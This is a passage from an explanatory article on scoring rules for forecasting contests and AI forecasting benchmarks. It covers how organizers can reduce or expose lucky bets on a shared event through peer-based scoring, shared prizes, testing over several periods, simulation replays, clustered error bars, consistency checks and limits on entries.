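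To make the estimate for each entrant, the program finds the other entrants who were most accurate against the actual outcomes, typically the top 5%, and averages their forecasts on each question. The entrant's penalty on a question is the squared distance between their own forecast and this average, and the entrant with the lowest total penalty wins.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if organizers could score forecasts directly against the true probabilities, honest reporting would be an equilibrium under a wide range of conditions. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which is about rules that make honesty strictly best against every possible set of rival reports. In an equilibrium, honesty only has to be best for forecasters who expect their rivals to be honest and are unsure what those rivals believe. The proof covers only the ideal version with known probabilities,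 and they found WOMAC itself too complicated to analyse in this way.

They did test how well it measures skill, using data from two past contests. From the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest, they took the 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions. From IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, they took 58 questions and the 304 most active forecasters. They scored each person on 5 to 40 randomly chosen questions, then checked how well those scores predicted the person's Brier score on ten other questions. They repeated this 150 times for each number of questions.

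In both contests, WOMAC scores predicted later results better than ordinary Brier scores did, though the advantage was smaller in the IARPA data. In the Astral Codex Ten data, the advantage shrank as the number of questions grew, as one would expect, since luck matters less in a longer contest. The size of the field (100 or 1,683 people) and the exact share of the best peers the program averaged made little difference.

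A weakness of the test is that the ten other questions came from the same contest, so an event that affected several questions could appear on both sides of the comparison. Someone who guessed right about that event would do well on both, and the test would count this as skill. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that past data also can't show whether WOMAC makes people more honest.

### Whether WOMAC stops a bet on a shared event

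WOMAC's theory assumes that the questions are independent, so the hidden coin is a hard test for it. Suppose 100 entrants forecast 100 flips, the hidden coin lands heads, and so do at least 59 of the flips. A few entrants bet on heads and report 2/3, while everyone else reports 50%. Those few are then the most accurate, and their forecasts enter the average of the best five peers that everyone else has to match.

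| Entrants who bet on heads | Penalty per flip for those who bet | Penalty per flip for those who reported 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.028 |

A lone gambler loses even when the bet is right, because the peers they have to match all reported 50%. This is an improvement on the usual rule, under which the same bet would have won almost half the time. But once four entrants back the same side, they all beat the honest ones. If six entrants bet on heads, six bet on tails and 88 report honestly, each of the twelve gamblers has about an 8% chance of winning, the same as under the usual rule.

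A contest with hundreds of entrants will usually have enough people on each side of an election, many of whom sincerely expect their side to win, that WOMAC would take its estimates from whichever group turned out to be right. WOMAC's protection against a lone gambler would also make an entrant lose if they were the only one with real evidence about the coin.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest grouping related questions into clusters and running WOMAC separately on each one. That would stop a lucky guess about the election from influencing the estimates on other topics. But within the election cluster, the most accurate peers would still be the ones who had guessed the result. It might work better to choose peers only by their record on unrelated questions and then use their average for the election cluster, but nobody seems to have tested this.

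### Sharing the prize instead of picking a winner

The impossibility theorem applies to contests with a single winner. An organizer who is willing to split the prize could pay all the entrants their ELF chances in cash, as shares of the pool. The payments would involve no lottery, and honesty would maximise each entrant's expected payment. (Someone who dislikes risk might still hedge to make their payment steadier. The lottery removes that motive too, because there is only one prize to win or lose.)

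Such payments would vary little between bots. With a pool of $50,000 and 274 bots, each would start with $182, and none could earn more than $365. A bot with an average Brier score 0.05 better than its rivals' would get $192. Sylvain explains that Metaculus chose to square the totals in its own formula to avoid flat prizes.

Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with five forecasters, 30 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. One forecaster earns 40 points on every question, and an equally good one joins halfway through. A third earns 10 points on every question, and the other two have negative scores. The positive totals are 1,200, 600 and 300. The formula pays in proportion to the squares of these totals, so the prizes are $762, $190 and $48. Prizes proportional to the totals themselves would be $571, $286 and $143.

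Making prizes proportional to squared scores rewards risk slightly, because each extra point is worth more to contestants who already have many. In one bot tournament, Metaculus paid $4,477 to the winner, which scored 3,833 points, and $1,326 to the tenth-place bot, which scored 2,087. At those rates, one more point was worth about $2.34 to the winner and $1.27 to the bot in tenth.

The effect on a single forecast is small for a bot with thousands of points (80.4% instead of 80% in the earlier example), but it grows with the power in the formula. If prizes depended on the tenth power of the total instead of the square, the best report would be about 84%. As the power rises, the bot with the highest total wins a larger share of the money, and the contest approaches the usual winner-takes-all rule.

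Some natural-looking formulas are much steeper. An organizer might give each entrant a share of the pool proportional to the product of the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes, which is e raised to their total logarithmic score. If a large field of rivals all report 60%, an entrant who believes 80% would then maximise their expected prize by reporting 100%.

Under the squared formula, the incentive to bet on a shared event is strongest for bots whose expected total is near zero, as in the earlier example with 60 related questions. But at the bot tournament's rates, a correct bet would earn such a bot only about $35, too little to explain why anyone would make one.

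Dividing by the sum of everyone's scores can also distort forecasts, as in the two-person example where the best report was 72%. The distortion nearly disappears with many questions, because one outcome hardly changes the sum. If prizes were proportional to total scores over 100 unrelated questions, and many rivals reported 90%, the 80% forecaster would do best by reporting about 79.8%.

In play-money contests, the traders' total balance stays constant unless money leaves the system. Witkowski and colleagues point out that an organizer can therefore award a single prize by lottery, giving each trader a chance proportional to their final balance. Traders then do best by maximising their expected balance.

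### Which rules organizers use

Of these remedies, only shared prizes are in regular use. Metaculus applies its tournament formula to all its competitions unless a contest's page gives different rules. Contests such as Kaggle's still rank entrants by score and reward those at the top.

Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, nobody had used ELF or Multiplicative Weights in a "meaningful competition". They think the randomness puts organizers off, which is why they wanted a deterministic rule. A lottery could give the prize to the entrant in 150th place out of 274, which would be hard to explain to the most accurate one. Technical difficulty isn't the reason, since Witkowski and colleagues note that organizers could run either of their lotteries in a spreadsheet.

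These rules are even harder to apply to a benchmark that offers no prize. Developers on ForecastBench compete for a public rank beside the superforecasters, and the organizers can't award that rank by lottery. If they drew a winner at random and published the scores, readers would still sort the entrants by score, so a developer who wanted to top that list would have the same reason to gamble as before.

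## Designing questions and reports that expose a lucky gamble

Organizers who keep the usual ranking can still choose questions that make a gamble less likely to succeed, and publish information alongside the scores that makes a successful gamble easier to recognize.

### Testing over several periods

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date. Changing only the deadlines isn't enough. If a forecaster answers in September 2024, questions that resolve in spring 2025 and questions that resolve in autumn 2025 depend on the same unknown election result, so one guess decides both sets. If the organizers move the second forecast date to March 2025, the forecaster already knows who won and has to bet on a different uncertain event.

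Suppose each period has its own hidden coin, with the same 2/3 or 1/3 chances as before. Under the Brier score, a committed forecaster who guesses the coin correctly beats a calibrated rival by 0.028 per question, and one who guesses wrong loses by 0.083. The committed forecaster must therefore again be right about more than three-quarters of the coins to come out ahead. The next table ignores luck in the individual flips.

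| Periods | Right guesses needed | Chance that one gambler beats the calibrated forecaster | Chance that at least one of 100 gamblers does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 19% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 40 | 31 | 0.03% | 3% |

The last column assumes that the 100 gamblers guess independently. With that many gamblers, one can still finish ahead of the calibrated forecaster after ten periods, but by a smaller margin. A gambler who gets eight of ten guesses right leads by 0.0056 per question, a fifth of the lead from one lucky guess in a single period. A slightly more skilled rival could overcome that lead.

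New models can be backtested on only a few periods, because the questions need outcomes the model can't have learned in training. The usable window runs from the end of the training data to the day of the test. Paleka and colleagues found that this window is shrinking, because developers release models sooner after the data end and replace them faster. The stated end dates also aren't exact. A 2024 version of GPT-4o normally behaved as if its data ended in October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its data ran to November 2023, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed the date, since the press had discussed the visit in October, but it is prudent to leave a margin of a few months after the stated end date.

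If a model's data end in March and researchers test it at the end of December, a three-month margin leaves six months, enough for two three-month periods. Using six one-month periods instead would limit them to short-range questions, and one war or recession could affect all six. Testing a forecaster on ten presidential elections would take about 40 years.

Backtests can also leak information about later events, and testing over several periods would not reveal this. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to dates before 2020, and the search engine still returned pages about US politics, presumably because of what happened on that day in 2021. A model with such a search tool could pick up hints about the main event of every period and choose the right side each time, which would look like skill in the results.

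### Replaying a simulated world

In a simulation, researchers can run the same period as often as they like. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses a model of disease spread, a strategy game similar to Civilization and an open-source version of SimCity. The program runs a simulated world to a certain point, saves it and writes a report on it. The AI system then answers questions about what happens next. The program replays the world from the save point, typically 1,000 times with different random numbers, and records the share of replays in which each event happens. If that share is q and the forecast is f, the penalty is (f − q)².

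If the hidden coin lands after the save point, it will come up heads in about half of the replays, so q is close to 1/2 for every flip. A forecaster who reports 1/2 gets a penalty near zero and one who reports 2/3 gets about 0.028, and no single lucky result can change that order.

However, this protects only against bets on what happens after the save point. The models read a written report, while the replays start from the full saved state, so any detail of that state the report leaves out is the same in all 1,000 replays. A correct guess about such a detail would improve the score on every question it affects. The same goes for a correct guess about the simulator's rules, such as how often disasters strike a city.

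It is also unclear how well these scores reflect real forecasting ability. Across models, their rank correlation was 0.90 with the FutureEval leaderboard and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for the models' general ability, the confidence intervals for all three correlations included zero. They add that the simulators are simpler than the real world and probably in the models' training data.

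### Error bars for questions that share an event

Most benchmarks are scored on only one version of history, but their organizers can still report how little it proves. Suppose a benchmark has 400 flips that depend on one hidden coin. The coin lands heads, and so do 267 of the flips. The forecaster who reported 2/3 beats the one who reported 1/2 by 0.028 per flip. If the organizers treat the flips as independent, they get a standard error of 0.008 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.013 to 0.043, which makes the first forecaster look clearly better. But if they could rerun the whole contest, including the hidden coin, the difference would vary with a standard deviation of 0.056, about seven times the standard error they calculated.

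The usual correction is to group the questions by shared event and measure how much the results vary between groups. Suppose the 400 flips depend on five hidden coins, with 80 flips each, and the gambler guesses four of the five correctly. The gambler's lead is about 0.028 in four groups and −0.083 in the fifth, for an average of 0.0056. The variation between groups gives a standard error of about 0.022, whereas treating the flips as independent would again have given 0.008.

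With one hidden coin there is only one group, so the organizers can't measure variation between groups. With a handful of groups they can, but the estimate is still unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that standard confidence intervals can fail on small sets of grouped questions, even when corrected for the grouping.

Benchmarks differ in whether their error bars account for related questions. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) sorts 4,974 forecasting questions into 4,119 clusters by event or data series and calculates its error bars from the clusters. The clusters average 1.2 questions each, so this probably accounts for different versions of the same question, but not for an election that affects dozens of clusters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper on Prophet Arena, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling individual scores, which treats them as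 independent. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that resamples whole clusters instead.

Asking the same question on several dates has a similar effect. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) turns 322 market questions into 1,610 by asking each one on five dates. If a forecaster's errors were the same on all five dates, treating the 1,610 as independent would make the error bars 2.2 times too narrow.

Clustering takes very little computation. Deciding which questions belong together is harder, because the organizers may not recognise a shared event until it has happened, and some events affect nearly every question.

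Organizers can also publish a range of ranks for each entrant. Xu and colleagues compute these ranges from the same random samples of tasks they used to estimate the winner's curse. Each range covers at least 80% of a model's results. The two models that tied for first on SWE-bench Verified each range from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues then put models in the same tier if their ranges all share at least one rank. The top tier has 13 of the 173 models, or 24 if the ranges cover 95% of the results. On one instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, 19 of 81 models are in the top tier.

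Tiers describe the uncertainty and may also weaken the incentive to gamble, because a developer in a tier of 13 has less to gain from overtaking the other 12. But rank ranges have the same weakness as error bars if the program samples questions one at a time. In the contest with 400 flips and one hidden coin, the gambler would finish first in nearly every sample, and the program would publish a range of first to first.

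### Asking about the event itself

An organizer who knows which event the questions all depend on can ask for the probability of that event and for forecasts conditional on each outcome. In the student loan example, the honest forecast of 60% follows from a 50% chance that a Republican wins the election and forecasts of 80% if a Republican wins and 40% if a Democrat wins. A forecaster who gives those three answers but reports 80% overall has contradicted themselves.

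Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automate ten tests of this kind. Their software writes sets of logically related questions, puts each question to the model separately, and checks whether the answers obey the rules of probability. The simplest check is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The check that best fits a shared event requires that

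P(loans) = P(loans if R wins) × P(R wins) + P(loans if R loses) × P(R loses).

They measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's numbers. If a forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero when a and b add up to 100%. When they are 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check.

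A model can fail the shared-event check without gambling. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed it on 47% of the question sets based on forecasting sites and 45% of those based on news articles. Newer models may do better, but an organizer would need to know the usual failure rate before treating a contradiction as a sign of gambling. The check was also a poor guide to accuracy. Across the models tested, the size of the contradictions correlated only 0.20 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and −0.11 on questions from news. For a check on the probability that two events both happen, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71.

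One way a gambler can pass the shared-event check is to give a Republican win 100%, so that 80% is the correct overall answer. The forecasts are then coherent, and only a comparison with outside evidence exposes the bet. For example, if a prediction market gives the Republicans a 50% chance, a forecaster who claims certainty stands out.

The other way, which is harder to catch, is to give a Republican win 50%, like the market, and say that collections have an 80% chance of resuming whoever wins. Those answers also imply 80% overall. If the Republicans win, nobody can score the false answer about a Democratic win, and if the Democrats win, the gambler has lost the bet anyway. An organizer would notice only by comparing the answers for each outcome with other forecasters' answers and seeing that the gambler apparently thinks the election makes no difference.

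Developers can also make a model more consistent without making it forecast better. When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions on particular consistency checks, the model improved on those checks but did not reliably improve on others or in accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including the one for shared events.

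These questions add work. With 45 questions that depend on an election, the organizer needs 136 forecasts from each entrant: one for the election and three for each question. The comparison also requires a market or crowd estimate for the shared event. Someone has to think of that event in advance, and few people writing a benchmark in 2019 would have included a question about a pandemic.

A forecaster who gives the Republicans 90% may have good reason to disagree with the market, but the comparison will still make them look like a gambler. Organizers can publish the gap between a forecaster and the market for readers to interpret. If they subtract points for it, they will reward copying the market.

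### What each score misses

Paleka and colleagues advise benchmarks to report at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration, because each has different weaknesses.

The Brier score gives little weight to rare events. In one example, half of the questions are coin tosses and half are about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on the coin tosses, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another answers 5% on every rare-event question but predicts the coin tosses better, cutting the penalty there from 0.25 to 0.15, for a clearly better average of 0.099. Under the logarithmic score, the two are almost equal, at −0.347 for the first and −0.338 for the second, if the second forecaster's coin-toss forecasts are calibrated reports of about 82% or 18%.

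For the same reason, Lee and colleagues base their score for rare events on the logarithmic score. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster reports 5%, the expected Brier penalty rises by 0.0016, the same as for reporting 54% when the chance is 50%. Their score penalizes the first error almost eight times as much as the second. They select rare events by their probability, before drawing any outcome. Citing earlier research, they note that scoring only the rare events that happened would reward forecasters who exaggerate the chances of such events.

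The logarithmic score is much more sensitive than the Brier score to mistakes in the answer key. If the organizers record the wrong outcome for a share η of questions, an event with true probability p is recorded as Yes with probability η + (1 − 2η)p, which is the best report under any strictly proper score. With an error rate of 2%, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.1% chance should report about 2.1%. Doing so improves the expected logarithmic score by 0.044 but the expected Brier score by only 0.0004.

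Paleka and colleagues analyse a cruder response, in which a forecaster never goes below some limit t or above 1 − t. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the best limit under the logarithmic score is

t = 2η / (1 + 2η),

or about 3.8% with an error rate of 2%. The average gain over honest reporting is small, at 0.0008, because few questions in that example are near 0% or 100%. Error rates of this size are realistic. One automated method of resolving questions made mistakes on 1% to 5% of them.

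Limiting the penalty can create a different problem. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses a probability floor of 0.001 in its logarithmic score, so the worst possible penalty is about 6.9. If an organizer applies such a floor only to the probability of the outcome that happened, anyone who believes an event has less than about a 0.27% chance expects a better score from reporting 0% than from reporting that belief. Reporting 0% removes the small penalty they would otherwise get when the event doesn't happen, and the floor limits their penalty when it does. Limiting the forecasts themselves, as Metaculus does, avoids this problem.

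A Murphy diagram can show whether the choice of score affects how forecasters rank. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted mix of simple scores, one for each threshold at which someone might act on a forecast. The diagram plots each forecaster's average penalty at every threshold. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster does better under every proper score that gives some weight to each threshold. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives an example of two forecasting systems that never forecast a probability above 50%. Their curves are identical above that point, so a proper score that gives weight only to higher thresholds ranks them equally, although one is better.

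Reporting several scores catches forecasters who claim too much certainty, but it doesn't expose a lucky bet on the hidden coin. The honest forecaster's 1/2 and the gambler's 2/3 lead to different decisions only at thresholds between the two. If at least two-thirds of the flips land heads, the gambler has the lower penalty at each of those thresholds and so wins under the Brier score, the logarithmic score and any other strictly proper score. Calibration also favours the gambler. If exactly two-thirds land heads, the events the gambler put at 67% happened 67% of the time, and so did the events the honest forecaster put at 50%.

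### Edge over the crowd and risk-adjusted scores

Paleka and colleagues also suggest measuring how much a forecaster improves on the human crowd. Copying the crowd then scores zero, so organizers can give models the market price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, define this improvement as the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's and prove that the measure is strictly proper. ForecastBench makes the same comparison on market questions. *FutureSim* (2026) also proves strict propriety for a Brier skill score that covers questions where forecasters name the possible answers themselves.

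Other ways of comparing forecasters can be improper. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that the parimutuel gambling score, which treats forecasts as bets against rival forecasts, is proper only in a special case.

It takes many questions to establish that a forecaster has an edge over the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an organizer needs about 350 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02, and about 1,400 for an edge of 0.01. They assume that the forecaster typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points and that the questions are independent. If the questions came in blocks of ten with the same answer, the organizer would need 3,500 forecasts instead of 350. And if all 350 questions depended on one hidden coin flip that the market put at 50%, a gambler who guessed the flip correctly would have an apparent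 edge of 0.028 and would probably pass the test.

Investors often judge a fund by its average return divided by how much its returns fluctuate, and Paleka and colleagues mention this as a possible model for forecasting. Ranking forecasters by such a ratio would be improper, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's variance formula makes it possible to show. Suppose the market price is b, and a forecaster believes p and reports r. The expected edge is (b − p)² − (r − p)², and its standard deviation on one question is 2|r − b|√(p(1 − p)). If p and r are both above b, the ratio is

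[2(p − b) − (r − b)] / [2√(p(1 − p))],

which rises as r falls towards the market price. With a market price of 60% and a belief of 80%, the honest report has a ratio of 0.25, and a report of 61% has a ratio of 0.49. The forecaster does best by barely disagreeing with the market, which hides most of what they know.

Subtracting a penalty for variance has the same effect, but weaker. If the organizer subtracts the variance from the expected edge, the best report in this example is about 72%.

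A risk adjustment can also miss the gamble it is meant to catch. Within one period, the gambler's lead may look steady across questions because they all depend on the same correct guess. The risk becomes visible only across several periods, when the gambler does very well in some and very badly in others. Publishing each entrant's score for every period would show this without giving anyone a reason to misreport, provided that readers don't start ranking entrants by steadiness.

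### Limits on feedback and entries

Monroe and colleagues suggest that organizers should reveal less of the leaderboard during a contest, because forecasters who know they are far ahead or far behind have the strongest reasons to misreport. MacKay needed some idea of where he stood to protect his lead in the World Cup contest, and so did Staněk when he changed his portfolio to climb the M6 rankings.

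Hiding the leaderboard deprives entrants of scores they use to find faults in their systems, and the benchmark loses the attention that a live ranking attracts. It also works best when few forecasters compete. An entrant who faces 273 rivals can tell without a leaderboard that the best of them will probably score very well, and that honest forecasts may not beat that score.

Foresight Arena hides the rivals' forecasts instead. Each system first submits a code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. After the deadline, it reveals the forecasts, and a program checks that they match the code. This prevents entrants from waiting to see which side of a bet fewer rivals have chosen, although they can still guess this from market prices.

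Limits on the number of entries stop a developer from backing both sides of a shared event with two entries. Testing over five periods makes this tactic only slightly harder. A developer could cover every combination of five guesses with 32 entries, and seven carefully chosen entries guarantee that at least one gets four or more right. That entry would be expected to beat a calibrated forecaster.

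Such limits work only as well as the organizers' identity checks. Foresight Arena allows one submission per system in each round, but anyone with an Ethereum address can register, and a developer can create any number of them. Strict limits also stop developers who have a good reason to enter several systems, such as comparing two models, from doing so.

Even if organizers limit entries, a developer can try dozens of versions in private and submit one that just happened to favor the right outcomes on past events. To find out whether that version has any skill, the organizers need questions about events that were still undecided when the developer chose it.
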